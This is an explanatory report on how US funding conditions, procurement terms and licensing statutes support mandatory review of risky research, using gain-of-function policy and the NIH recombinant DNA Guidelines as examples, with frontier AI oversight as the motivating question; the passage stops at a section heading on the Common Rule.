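# Funding Conditions, Procurement Terms and Licensing Statutes as Legal Bases for Research Review

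## What gives a government power to review research

Research review is a required examination of the risks of planned or ongoing research by someone with the power to stop the work, change it or withhold support for it. Governments use it mainly for work that could harm people far outside the laboratory, such as experiments that might make a virus spread more easily. Some legal researchers have asked whether similar controls could apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government needs a legal basis to require review. In the United States, it can make review a condition of a grant or purchasing contract, or pass a law that binds everyone who does the work.

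### One experiment, two funders

Suppose a virologist plans to alter a seasonal influenza virus to study how it attaches to human cells. Specialists who read the plan see a real chance that the altered virus would spread more easily and that an escape from the laboratory would cause a serious outbreak. Seasonal influenza is not one of the select agents, the listed pathogens that US laboratories must register to hold, so the law on those agents does not apply.

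If the virologist works at a university and wants a federal grant, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) governs the application. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. Projects that might turn into such work can receive money only after review. The virologist must declare the risk in writing, a university committee must help weigh it against the expected benefits, and an independent federal body must examine the project before the funding agency decides. Federally funded projects of this kind remain on hold until agencies finish setting up this process.

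If the same virologist ran the same protocol at a company that lives on venture capital and takes no federal money for life-science research, nobody would have to examine the experiment before it started. The U.S. Government strongly encourages such companies to set up equivalent oversight, and a company that declines may find it harder to win federal grants or contracts later. An institution that takes some federal life-science money, by contrast, must also report the risky projects that others pay for. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities would need further legislation.

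The gap is sizable. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The estimate covers all such research, most of it presumably routine, and some of those companies take federal money. Nobody has a comparable figure for dangerous experiments that escape review.

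Private money pays for most frontier AI work, so a review duty attached only to federal grants would miss most of what the leading developers do. A government that wants to examine that work needs to know what other legal authority it has over the developers, or could obtain.

### Conditions and commands

A funding condition, or grant condition, is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for a government grant and can avoid by declining the grant. A procurement term is a duty written into a contract under which the government buys goods or services. A licensing statute is a law that forbids an activity without official permission, regardless of who funds it.

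Grant conditions and procurement terms bind a laboratory only if it accepts the grant or makes the sale. A licensing statute applies without the laboratory's consent, and anyone who wants to avoid it has to give up the activity or move it somewhere the law does not apply.

The clearest recent account of this difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, alleged that Louisiana prison officers shaved his head in breach of a federal law that protects prisoners' religious exercise. The state's prison system had taken federal money and agreed, as a condition, to answer certain lawsuits under that law. The officers had not agreed to this, and the Court held, six to three, that Landor could not sue them personally for damages.

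Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned from contract law. Congress offers money on stated terms, and the terms bind a recipient who accepts them knowingly and freely. If the recipient breaks them, Congress can usually cut off the money. Any further penalty requires the consent of whoever would bear it, because "Congress's power to spend money does not include the power to regulate."

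Landor's lawyers gave several reasons why the officers could be liable without having consented. They argued that the officers were agents of a prison system that had agreed, but the majority answered that an agent does not become liable for a contract that only the employer made. They also argued that federal money reached the officers through their paychecks. Gorsuch replied that this theory would let Congress regulate anyone who received a penny of federal spending, even indirectly.

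According to the majority, the three dissenting justices considered this requirement of direct consent an empty formality because Congress could have bound the officers by taking extra steps. The majority agreed that Congress could have made the grant depend on each officer signing a separate agreement with the federal government, or on Louisiana passing its own law against officers who break the rules. Likewise, a funding agency that wants individual scientists or outside partners to face more than a loss of funding needs their agreement as well as the university's, or else a law from a legislature with authority over them.

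Recipients sometimes give up government funding rather than accept its conditions. Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, left the federal funding programs to keep its autonomy after losing a 1984 Supreme Court case over the federal ban on sex discrimination in education. Few research universities could afford to do that, but a company with other income or a laboratory with a wealthy backer could.

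Biosafety specialists worry about this kind of exit. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that year's federal policy on risky pathogen research. Like its predecessors, the policy covered only federally funded work, and participants raised fears that research would move to less regulated places at home or abroad. Those fears come from people who run such oversight, but the workshop did not measure how much work had moved.

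### Where the authority comes from

Congress's power to attach conditions to grants comes from the Spending Clause of the Constitution, which lets it raise and spend money for the "general Welfare". James Madison thought Congress could spend only to carry out its other listed powers, such as regulating commerce, while Alexander Hamilton read the clause as a separate and wider power. The Supreme Court adopted Hamilton's reading in 1936, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) recounts. Gouverneur Morris, who helped draft the Constitution, had wanted to go further and give Congress a general power to regulate for the public good. He apparently tried to do this by changing a comma in the clause to a semicolon, but Roger Sherman noticed the change.

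The resulting power covers a broad range of subjects but has weak force. Congress can attach conditions to money in fields where it might have no authority to give orders. For example, it got a national drinking age of 21 by withholding a small share of highway funds from states that set a lower one. The states, not Congress, then bound drinkers by changing their own laws.

The one exception to the need for consent is that Congress can punish people who steal federal funds or bribe the officials who handle them, because such laws protect the money itself. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Landor* to extend this exception to laws that merely advance the policy behind a grant. A duty to submit privately funded experiments for review would protect the public rather than federal funds, so on the majority's reasoning the exception would give it little support.

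The government's power to set procurement terms comes from its position as a customer, which lets it decide what to buy, from whom and on what terms, much as a private buyer can. Congress has given the President wide room to set purchasing policy through the Procurement Act. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, courts have generally upheld presidential contract terms that have a "reasonably close nexus" to the act's aim of economical and efficient purchasing. That test is easier to meet than the one for grants, where the President has to find the authority in whatever Congress enacted for the program.

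Federal licensing statutes usually rest on the power to regulate commerce among the states. Under this power, Congress can give orders and enforce them with court judgments and punishment. In *Landor*, Gorsuch gave the example of airlines, which must hold a federal certificate to operate across state lines whether or not they have ever received federal money. A licensing law for pathogen laboratories or AI developers would work the same way.

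The commerce power has limits too. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity. A company that raises capital, buys equipment and sells products across state lines looks much more like the airline. The harder cases would be small, noncommercial projects, such as the work of an amateur who is alone and has no plan to sell anything.

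State legislatures do not need a specific grant of power from the Constitution, which leaves them general authority over conduct within their borders. A state can therefore enact a licensing law, but its authority over work done elsewhere is limited.

### What a president can do without Congress

Terms attached to federal money can change within days. On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed agencies to add new terms to every life-science research grant and contract. Recipients must agree that compliance with the order is material to the government's decision to pay, so a violation could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages and penalties for knowingly making false claims for federal money. A violator may also lose current funding and up to five years of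 eligibility for new life-science grants. Two days after the signing, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

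The President could act so fast because Congress had already created the grant programs and given agencies some authority over their terms. The executive has no spending power of its own. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency can add a condition only if Congress has delegated the authority to do so, and that a recipient can challenge in court a condition that exceeds that authority.

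The same order could do far less about research without federal money. It called for a strategy within 180 days to "govern, limit, and track" such work, and for a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in officials' authority. More than a year later, the July 2026 policy still left private research to a working group that would explore regulatory and legislative options. An executive order tells agencies how to use the powers they have. It cannot create a new duty for a private laboratory that seeks nothing from the government unless an existing statute allows it. Presidents can try to stretch old statutes to new purposes, but LawAI concluded that a full licensing regime for frontier AI would almost certainly require new legislation.

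If a president can make a rule quickly, a president can also undo it. The 2024 policy discussed at the Nevada workshop was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but an executive order issued one day earlier directed that it be revised or replaced. Replacing the policy took much longer than halting it. The order allowed 120 days, which ran out in early September 2025, but the new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and was released publicly on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

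In a parallel case, the White House issued a policy on November 5, 2026, requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, praise the policy's technical standards and penalties but point out that private laboratories can still buy from anyone. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen every order, which would extend the policy's effect beyond its legal reach, but they have no duty to do so. Severance and Jordan propose the Senate bill S. 3741 and the House bill H.R. 10197 as a starting point for a law that covers every supplier.

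### Four questions for any review regime

Two regimes with the same legal basis can work very differently, so it helps to ask first who is covered. The reach of a rule is the set of people, institutions and projects that it legally binds. The reach of a grant or contract depends on who signed and what they agreed to, while the reach of a statute depends on how the legislature defined the activity and how far the legislature's jurisdiction extends.

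A trigger is the fact that brings a particular project under a review rule, such as a grant application, a listed pathogen, or the amount of computing power that a developer uses to train an AI model. A law that covers every laboratory in the country can still miss a dangerous experiment if the pathogen is not on its list. Broad descriptions of risk avoid that problem but leave more to judgment. Participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues studied complained that two institutions could apply the same vague policy quite differently.

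The third question is who decides. Often several people do, in sequence, and the first is usually the researcher, who has to recognize the risk and declare it. If the researcher wrongly reports no risk, even a well-qualified review board may never see the project. It also matters whether the board can forbid the work or only advise the agency funding it.

Finally, the penalties for breach differ. A funder can stop payment and bar the recipient from future awards, and a government customer can end a contract. A legislature can go further and provide for fines, court orders or prison. In the two influenza projects, the university could lose grants that support hundreds of people who had no part in the experiment. The company had no duty to seek review, so it risks only a less favorable reception if it later applies for federal money.

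## How a federal grant carries a duty of review

A funding agency can examine a project before it awards a grant, and it can write continuing duties into the award. For experiments that might create a pandemic virus, the US framework adopted in 2017 relied mainly on examining projects before the award. The July 2026 policy keeps that step and requires much more of researchers and universities before and after it.

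### The P3CO framework

Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) grew out of a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011 and 2012, NIH-funded studies of how H5N1 avian influenza could spread by the respiratory route raised fears that an altered virus might escape or that the published methods might help someone make one. In October 2014, after several unrelated safety incidents at government laboratories, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused funding for selected experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2017, OSTP described the kind of review that would let departments fund such work again. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published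 its version that December.

Under P3CO, a researcher applied for a grant in the usual way. If staff at the funding agency expected the project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, they referred the proposal to HHS. A group of departmental advisers weighed the risks against the benefits and recommended whether to fund the project and with what safeguards. The funding agency then decided.

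The advisers saw only the projects that the agency referred to them, and the best-known dispute about P3CO concerns a project it did not refer. Under a 2014 NIH grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1 and showed that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied. Critics argue that both should have. Defenders answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH was both funding the research and deciding whether anyone outside the agency would review it.

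Three projects are usually said to have gone through the full departmental review at HHS, but outsiders cannot easily confirm or update that number. HHS had said it would publicly identify the projects it approved, but the web page listing them is no longer active. The department did not publish its advisers' assessments or say how many proposals, if any, researchers withdrew after a referral. It defended this secrecy as a way to protect applicants' confidentiality and let reviewers speak frankly. No other federal agency set up a review process under the 2017 guidance.

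The small number of known projects may mean that the system was adequate, as supporters of the existing rules argued, or that agencies read the definition narrowly and referred too few projects. The published record does not show which explanation is correct.

A May 2024 policy would have merged P3CO with older rules on dual-use research, whose results someone could misuse to cause harm, and would have given universities more of the reviewing. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy soon after Executive Order 14292.

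### What the 2026 policy bans and what it sends to review

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 separates work that federal agencies may not fund at all from work that they may fund after review. The ban covers dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which has a two-part definition. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

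- making a biological agent more harmful;
- helping it get around immunity or a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it; and
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Research that only *could* lead to one of these outcomes, with the same potential for serious harm, is "potential DGOF research". Agencies may fund it after an outside review. The policy defines potential as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider "non-trivial", which excludes results that are technically possible but very improbable. Its example of serious harm is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

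P3CO's advisers could recommend funding research on an enhanced pathogen if they thought the benefits justified the risks. The new federal reviewers instead make sure that a borderline project does not fall into the banned category. If it does, the researcher has to redesign the experiment or find other funding.

The definitions also no longer depend on a list of pathogens, which makes the outcome of a review harder to predict. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research for new medicines and vaccines against the possible harm, but does not explain how much benefit would take a project out of a category that is supposed to be closed. Elsewhere the policy defines the required risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF research or potential DGOF research, although such a plan is meant to accompany potential DGOF research.

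Scientists noticed the policy's loose wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favored stricter controls, said the policy could prove either too permissive or too strict in practice, according to a Chinese-language report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all infectious disease research. According to the same report, 40 projects were paused in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies not directly connected to altering a pathogen. Those pauses came under the executive order, before the new policy existed, so they are imperfect evidence of how reviewers will behave, although the policy keeps much of the order's wording.

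ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected to the breadth of the banned categories. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting work that helps detect and treat disease (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

### From attestation to award

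Before applying for federal life-science funding, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work is DGOF research or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. Every applicant must do this, including the great majority who will report no concern. Under P3CO, agency staff had the main responsibility for spotting risky proposals. Now the investigator must assess the work first, and can lose federal funding for a deliberately false answer alone.

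An investigator who sees a possible problem must take it to the university's institutional review entity before submitting the proposal. This committee needs at least five members with enough life-science expertise to judge the work and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to add members of the local community and of the existing biosafety committee. The committee and the investigator prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits for the funding agency.

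The university must then vouch for the application. An official it has designated as its contact for DGOF research certifies "under penalty of law" that the proposal is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that it has evaluated every proposal for these risks and that the investigator's own attestation is correct. Both the investigator and the university are therefore committed in writing, and the university has a reason to check a scientific judgment that it might otherwise have left to the investigator.

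Agency staff read the attestations and look for risks that the applicant missed. They do not review a proposal further if it has no prospect of funding. If the agency is seriously considering a potential DGOF project, it asks the investigator and the university committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must set out changes that keep the experiment from becoming DGOF research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access and controls on what the researchers disclose.

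The agency passes these documents to the independent third-party review body. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. "Independent" cannot mean independent of the government, since the funding agencies set up the body and government officials may sit on it. The main difference from P3CO is that a single panel will serve the whole federal government, so a research funder will no longer depend on its own department's reviewers.

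The panel should send the agency a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security, senior officials can request a review that takes 30 days or less. The policy does not expressly make the recommendation binding. An agency that funded a project after the panel found it to be DGOF research would presumably be breaking the funding ban, but it might dispute the finding and argue that the ban did not apply.

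The panel can also look at projects that nobody flagged. It may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, which addresses the weakness that the Wuhan dispute exposed in P3CO. But the policy sets no minimum, so a panel with few staff could audit almost none.

If the agency decides to fund the research, the duty of review becomes part of the award. The agency must confirm that the investigator and the committee accept the terms, which require the investigator to follow the mitigation plan. The committee checks compliance at least once a year and sends any changes to the plan to the agency for approval. If the risk grows, the investigator must stop and notify the committee, the university's designated official and the agency. If the work may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and report within 24 hours.

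Investigators on projects that never went to the panel must also keep checking whether the work has become risky, and must stop and report if it has. This matters in biology because an experiment can accidentally produce a more dangerous organism, which no reviewer can fully predict from a proposal. The award terms include the penalties that Executive Order 14292 called for, and they allow an agency to treat one scientist's violation as the whole institution's.

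### Three laboratories, one experiment

The altered seasonal flu virus from the previous section could infect different tissues and spread more easily, and its escape could cause a serious outbreak. The experiment is therefore at least potential DGOF research.

Suppose three laboratories want to do the same research. One is at a university and is applying for an NIH grant. A second, in the same building, has money from a private foundation. The third belongs to a company that has investors but no federal funding.

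| | University project with a federal grant | Privately funded project at the same university | Company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the policy's definitions | Required | Required | Encouraged |
| Review before work starts | University committee, funding agency and federal panel | Risk-benefit assessment encouraged; no federal review | Equivalent oversight encouraged; no federal review |
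| Report to the government | With the application, and within 24 hours if the work may have become DGOF research | Once a year, through the university | None |
| If it is DGOF research | No federal funding; work must stop | University must report it; procedures to stop it encouraged | Procedures to stop it encouraged |

The foundation's project comes under the policy because of the university's other grants. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the definitions and have a system for finding risky projects funded from other sources. Once a year, it reports those projects to the federal agency that provides most of its life-science funding. The agency protects the information as proprietary where appropriate and includes it in an annual report to OSTP, the national security adviser and the White House budget office.

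Federal officials would therefore learn of the experiment, but perhaps too late to act, because a project that began shortly after one annual report could finish before the next. Even if they learned of it in time, the policy gives the agency no power to stop the work. The university could stop it, since it controls the building and employs the staff. It must also adopt procedures for "identifying and addressing" such research, whoever funds it, but the policy does not specify how much "addressing" requires.

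It is also unclear whether the university committee must review research that has no federal funding. One passage requires the committee to analyze the risks and benefits of "any" potential DGOF research, but another only encourages universities to develop such assessments for work without federal money. The narrower reading, that the requirement covers only federally funded research, seems better because the second passage deals specifically with private funding and the first requires that the findings go to the federal funding agency. A cautious university might still send both projects to the committee, if only to avoid having to explain later why it reviewed just one.

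The company has much less to do. The policy encourages equivalent oversight, but no standard defines it and no office checks for it. The federal panel reviews proposals that agencies are considering for funding, so a company that wanted the panel's opinion would apparently have no way to ask for it and would have to assemble its own reviewers.

The policy's warning about future funding and contracts would probably matter to a biotechnology firm that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but it has little force for a firm with no such plans. Even for those seeking government funding or contracts, its effect is uncertain because the policy doesn't specify who decides, what standard of proof applies or how long an exclusion lasts. Before excluding a company, an agency would have to find out what the company had been doing, which the company has no duty to report.

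Accepting even one federal life-science grant would change the company's position, because the policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations and partnerships as well as universities. The company would then need a review committee and a designated official, and it would have to report potential DGOF research that its investors paid for. A small grant could let the government see a large amount of private research, which is useful to the government but gives some companies a reason to turn the grant down.

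### What was still missing in late 2026

According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research by US entities needs further legislation. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier policies had not covered research without federal money. Executive Order 14292 ordered a strategy for such research, due at the start of November 2025, but the July 2026 policy still left the subject to an interagency group and set no deadline.

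NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that announced the policy to grant recipients, does not mention the group. It is unclear whether the group has begun work.

Most of the deadlines for setting up review of federally funded research have passed. Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to create the review panel. They had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to form their committees and name their officials. As of early December 2026, agencies appear not to have publicly announced the panel or their guidance. They may have made progress without announcing it, but applicants cannot use the panel until it opens.

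Delays have been common under this order. NTI pointed out that the companion policy on screening DNA purchases came out 15 months after its deadline. An NIH notice of June 2025, quoted by the University of Maine, suspended funding and other support for domestic projects that met the order's definition, including unfunded collaborations, at least until the new policy was in operation. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed these projects as paused in early September 2026.

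So the federally funded virologist in the example faces a halt for now, and no reviewer is available to lift it. The other two laboratories can continue. If the freeze lasts, it gives scientists with access to private money a reason to use it, and the experiments that move to private funding would be ones the government had singled out as risky.

### A binding board that would still control only grants

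The most developed proposal in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), or S. 854, would give reviewers more power without giving them wider reach. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the bill with Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, in March 2025. The Senate's homeland security committee approved it that July and reported it in September. AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), the American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the bill, showed no further progress as of May 2026.

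The President would appoint the board's nine members, including five life scientists and two national security experts from outside government. Anyone seeking federal life-science funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work was high-risk. The agency would check the answer and send high-risk proposals to the board, which would have 120 days to decide by majority vote. The board could also set minimum safety and security measures for work it allowed.

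The board's decision would bind the agency. An agency head could not award money for high-risk research without the board's approval, and agency staff could not try to influence the vote on a project their agency was funding. The bill would remove the doubt about whether an agency may overrule the panel. It would also prevent a later president from abolishing the board by executive order.

All of this still depends on an application for federal money. The board's mission is to determine "whether an agency may award Federal funding". The bill defines that funding as money an agency awards through a grant, contract or similar instrument. Its central prohibition applies to agency heads, and its duty to attest applies to those who seek or already have federal support. An applicant who lied could face suspension and debarment from federal awards, and prosecution for perjury. No provision forbids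 a laboratory from doing a high-risk experiment with its own money.

If the board turned down the university's proposal, the virologist could take the same protocol to the foundation or the company and proceed. The board might learn something about private work, because an institution that reports high-risk research, or active work with select agents, must disclose the funding sources for all of its active research. The board could ask for more details, but it could not block the private project, which would not need its permission.

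The bill would also miss the influenza experiment even at the federally funded laboratory. Its definition of high-risk research depends on the term "high-consequence pathogen", which excludes seasonal influenza unless a researcher has added genetic sequences from a more dangerous pathogen. A virologist who changed only the flu virus's own genes would probably fall outside the mandatory review. The 2026 executive policy would cover the same project because it focuses on outcomes, so the bill is narrower than the policy on this point.

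In 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed among Congress's options a law specifically covering gain-of-function research that receives no federal funding. Such a law would have to place the duty of review on whoever performs the experiment, so the foundation's laboratory and the company would need to go through review before starting.

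## Extending grant conditions to research paid for by others

Even without a law that binds everyone, a funding agency can reach some research it does not pay for by requiring institutions that accept its grants to apply its rules to all their work of the same kind, whoever sponsors it. The July 2026 policy makes limited use of this approach, since universities must check and report privately funded projects but need not send them for federal review. Two older sets of rules tried to go further. The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA make compliance across the whole institution a condition of NIH funding. The Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research, for years let each institution choose whether to extend it to research paid for by others.

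### The NIH Guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources, for example by inserting a frog gene into a bacterium. The technique dates from the early 1970s. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone could judge the hazards, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions. NIH turned their conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, ranging from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets with glove ports.

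Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explained to Congress that the first version of the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for their own grants. By 1982 the Guidelines were mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding. Under the April 2024 text, if an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, all such research that it conducts or sponsors must comply, "irrespective of the source of funding". NIH counts private entities as institutions, so a company that accepts an NIH grant for such research has the same duty.

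This affects the foundation-funded flu project from the previous section. If the virologist genetically engineers the virus, and anyone at the university has NIH money for recombinant work, the university's biosafety committee would almost certainly have to approve the experiment before it starts. The committee approves the risk assessment and the level of containment. Its approval is a real check on a project that has no federal money, but it does not replace the federal panel's review, because the committee considers how to do the experiment safely and would not normally ask whether the knowledge is worth the danger.

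If the virologist ignores the committee, NIH cannot take away the foundation's grant, but it can suspend or end its own funding for recombinant research at the university, or require the university to get NIH's approval in advance for any or all of its recombinant projects. Much of the harm would fall on the virologist's colleagues, which gives them and the administration a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

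*NIH Guidelines Overview*, a set of training slides, argues that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it. This is a good argument for covering all laboratories that share staff, equipment and ventilation. It also supports covering a nearby company, but NIH cannot impose the condition on a company that has no NIH grant.

When an institution has used NIH funds to develop recombinant material and then sponsors or joins a trial of it in people, the trial must also comply with the Guidelines, even if another sponsor pays. Giving the material to someone else does not by itself count as joining. A university therefore cannot avoid the rules by running its trial at a partner's clinic, but this provision would not cover an independent company that receives the material and tests it alone.

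### Why Congress did not cover private laboratories

In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to apply the Guidelines to all research, public and private. Ford set up an interagency committee under NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, and a subcommittee that included lawyers from the regulatory agencies reviewed the existing statutes.

They gave four laws detailed attention: the federal statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances and the transport of hazardous materials, and a section of the Public Health Service Act on the spread of communicable disease. Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology*, told a Senate subcommittee that no law or combination of laws would "clearly reach all research" and other uses of the technique. The transport law, for example, covers shipments, and the section on communicable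 disease was an awkward basis for controlling experiments that nobody had shown to cause disease.

Government lawyers also concluded that the President could not close the gap by executive order without statutory authority, particularly if a laboratory received no federal funds for other recombinant DNA research. If a laboratory did receive such funds, the government could reach it through its grants.

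The committee asked for a new law instead. Under its proposal, researchers would register their projects, laboratories would obtain licenses, and each license holder would accept responsibility for the people and activities at its facility. The committee also wanted the law to cover any "production or use" of recombinant DNA. A law limited to research would have left room for disputes over where research ended and pilot manufacturing began.

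Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills over the next two years. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that some of the bills would have created study commissions and others a licensing system, with fines from $1,000 to $50,000 and prison for some violations. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, in April 1977 and then rewrote it to set up a new regulatory commission. The main House bill, H.R. 11192, was more modest. *The Recombinant DNA Act* (Zimmerman) describes it as a two-year interim measure that would extend the Guidelines' safety requirements to private work, and as an attempt to find common ground after the previous year's "legislative morass". Both bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

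One reason is that the case for urgency weakened while Congress was debating. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory bacterium used in most of these experiments, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The journalist Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that the legislation was advancing just as some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work could be done safely. These scientists lobbied hard against the strictest provisions. Opponents of the legislation argued that a costly bureaucracy would hold back basic research and do little to improve safety.

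Supporters of a federal law also disagreed about local rules. Some wanted the law to stop cities and states from imposing stricter limits, while others would not accept a law that did, so a sponsor would lose votes either way. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978 that most of the controversy over the bills concerned this question.

Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technology's promise may also have mattered, since scientists had used it to make human insulin by 1978. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* emphasizes scientists' appeals to Congress, after which lawmakers' enthusiasm steadily cooled. Fredrickson was hardly neutral by then. He had helped ask for a law in 1977, but after revising the Guidelines he hoped that Congress would not try again, and complained of the bills' "medieval features".

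Congress had one more chance to act in January 1980, when Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced S. 2234, which would have required people outside the Guidelines only to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. The bill did not pass. By then the government had a procedure for companies to volunteer this information and was much less afraid of what they might be doing.

### Volunteers and a city ordinance

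NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its experiments, ask NIH to check the membership of its biosafety committee, and have new combinations of bacteria and DNA carriers certified as safe to use. Talbot recorded in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that 51 companies had registered committees by 1983. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many companies were doing recombinant DNA research.

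The 1978 Guidelines required NIH's approval for certain experiments of more than 10 liters, and companies submitted plans for large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon even though they had no duty to. Johnson reported that most industries had decided to comply. Companies had good reason to, because a firm that hoped to sell a new drug would eventually need federal approval, and an accident at an unregistered laboratory could have revived the bills in Congress. But a company could ignore NIH's decision without losing a grant. NIH also had limited power to keep trade secrets confidential, which Fredrickson considered an unsolved problem.

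Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH Guidelines legally binding. In 1976 its city council called for a six-month moratorium on the higher-containment work at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board studied the risks. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they were appointed. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions, which the council wrote into law in February 1977.

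Cambridge City Council's ordinance applied NIH's technical rules to institutions whether or not they accepted NIH grants. It required them to write a manual of their procedures, train laboratory staff and submit the manual to a city biohazards committee. The city could impose these requirements because Massachusetts municipalities have authority over local health and safety.

In late 1980 the Swiss-based firm Biogen announced plans for a manufacturing plant in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980) reports that Alfred Vellucci, a city councilor who had long campaigned on recombinant DNA research, wanted new rules partly because corporations would be doing the work instead of universities that relied on outside funding. In 1981 the council extended its recombinant DNA ordinance, adding annual inspections of large facilities, health checks for employees and advance notice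 of riskier research. Biogen had already said it would be happy to follow the NIH Guidelines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The city's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) defines a "person" to include corporations and firms.

Some people feared at the time that strict rules would drive Biogen and other firms out. However, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reported that more than 40 firms were doing recombinant DNA work in Cambridge by 2000. This is weak evidence about what licensing would do elsewhere, because Lipson and Chalfen had both worked for the city's health authorities, and the presence of Harvard and MIT would attract firms despite a good deal of paperwork. It does show that a private industry could grow under a binding local rule.

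Five other municipalities, including Princeton and Berkeley, adopted similar rules, as did the states of New York and Maryland. A company that wanted to avoid these rules could build somewhere else.

### The Common Rule and its optional box

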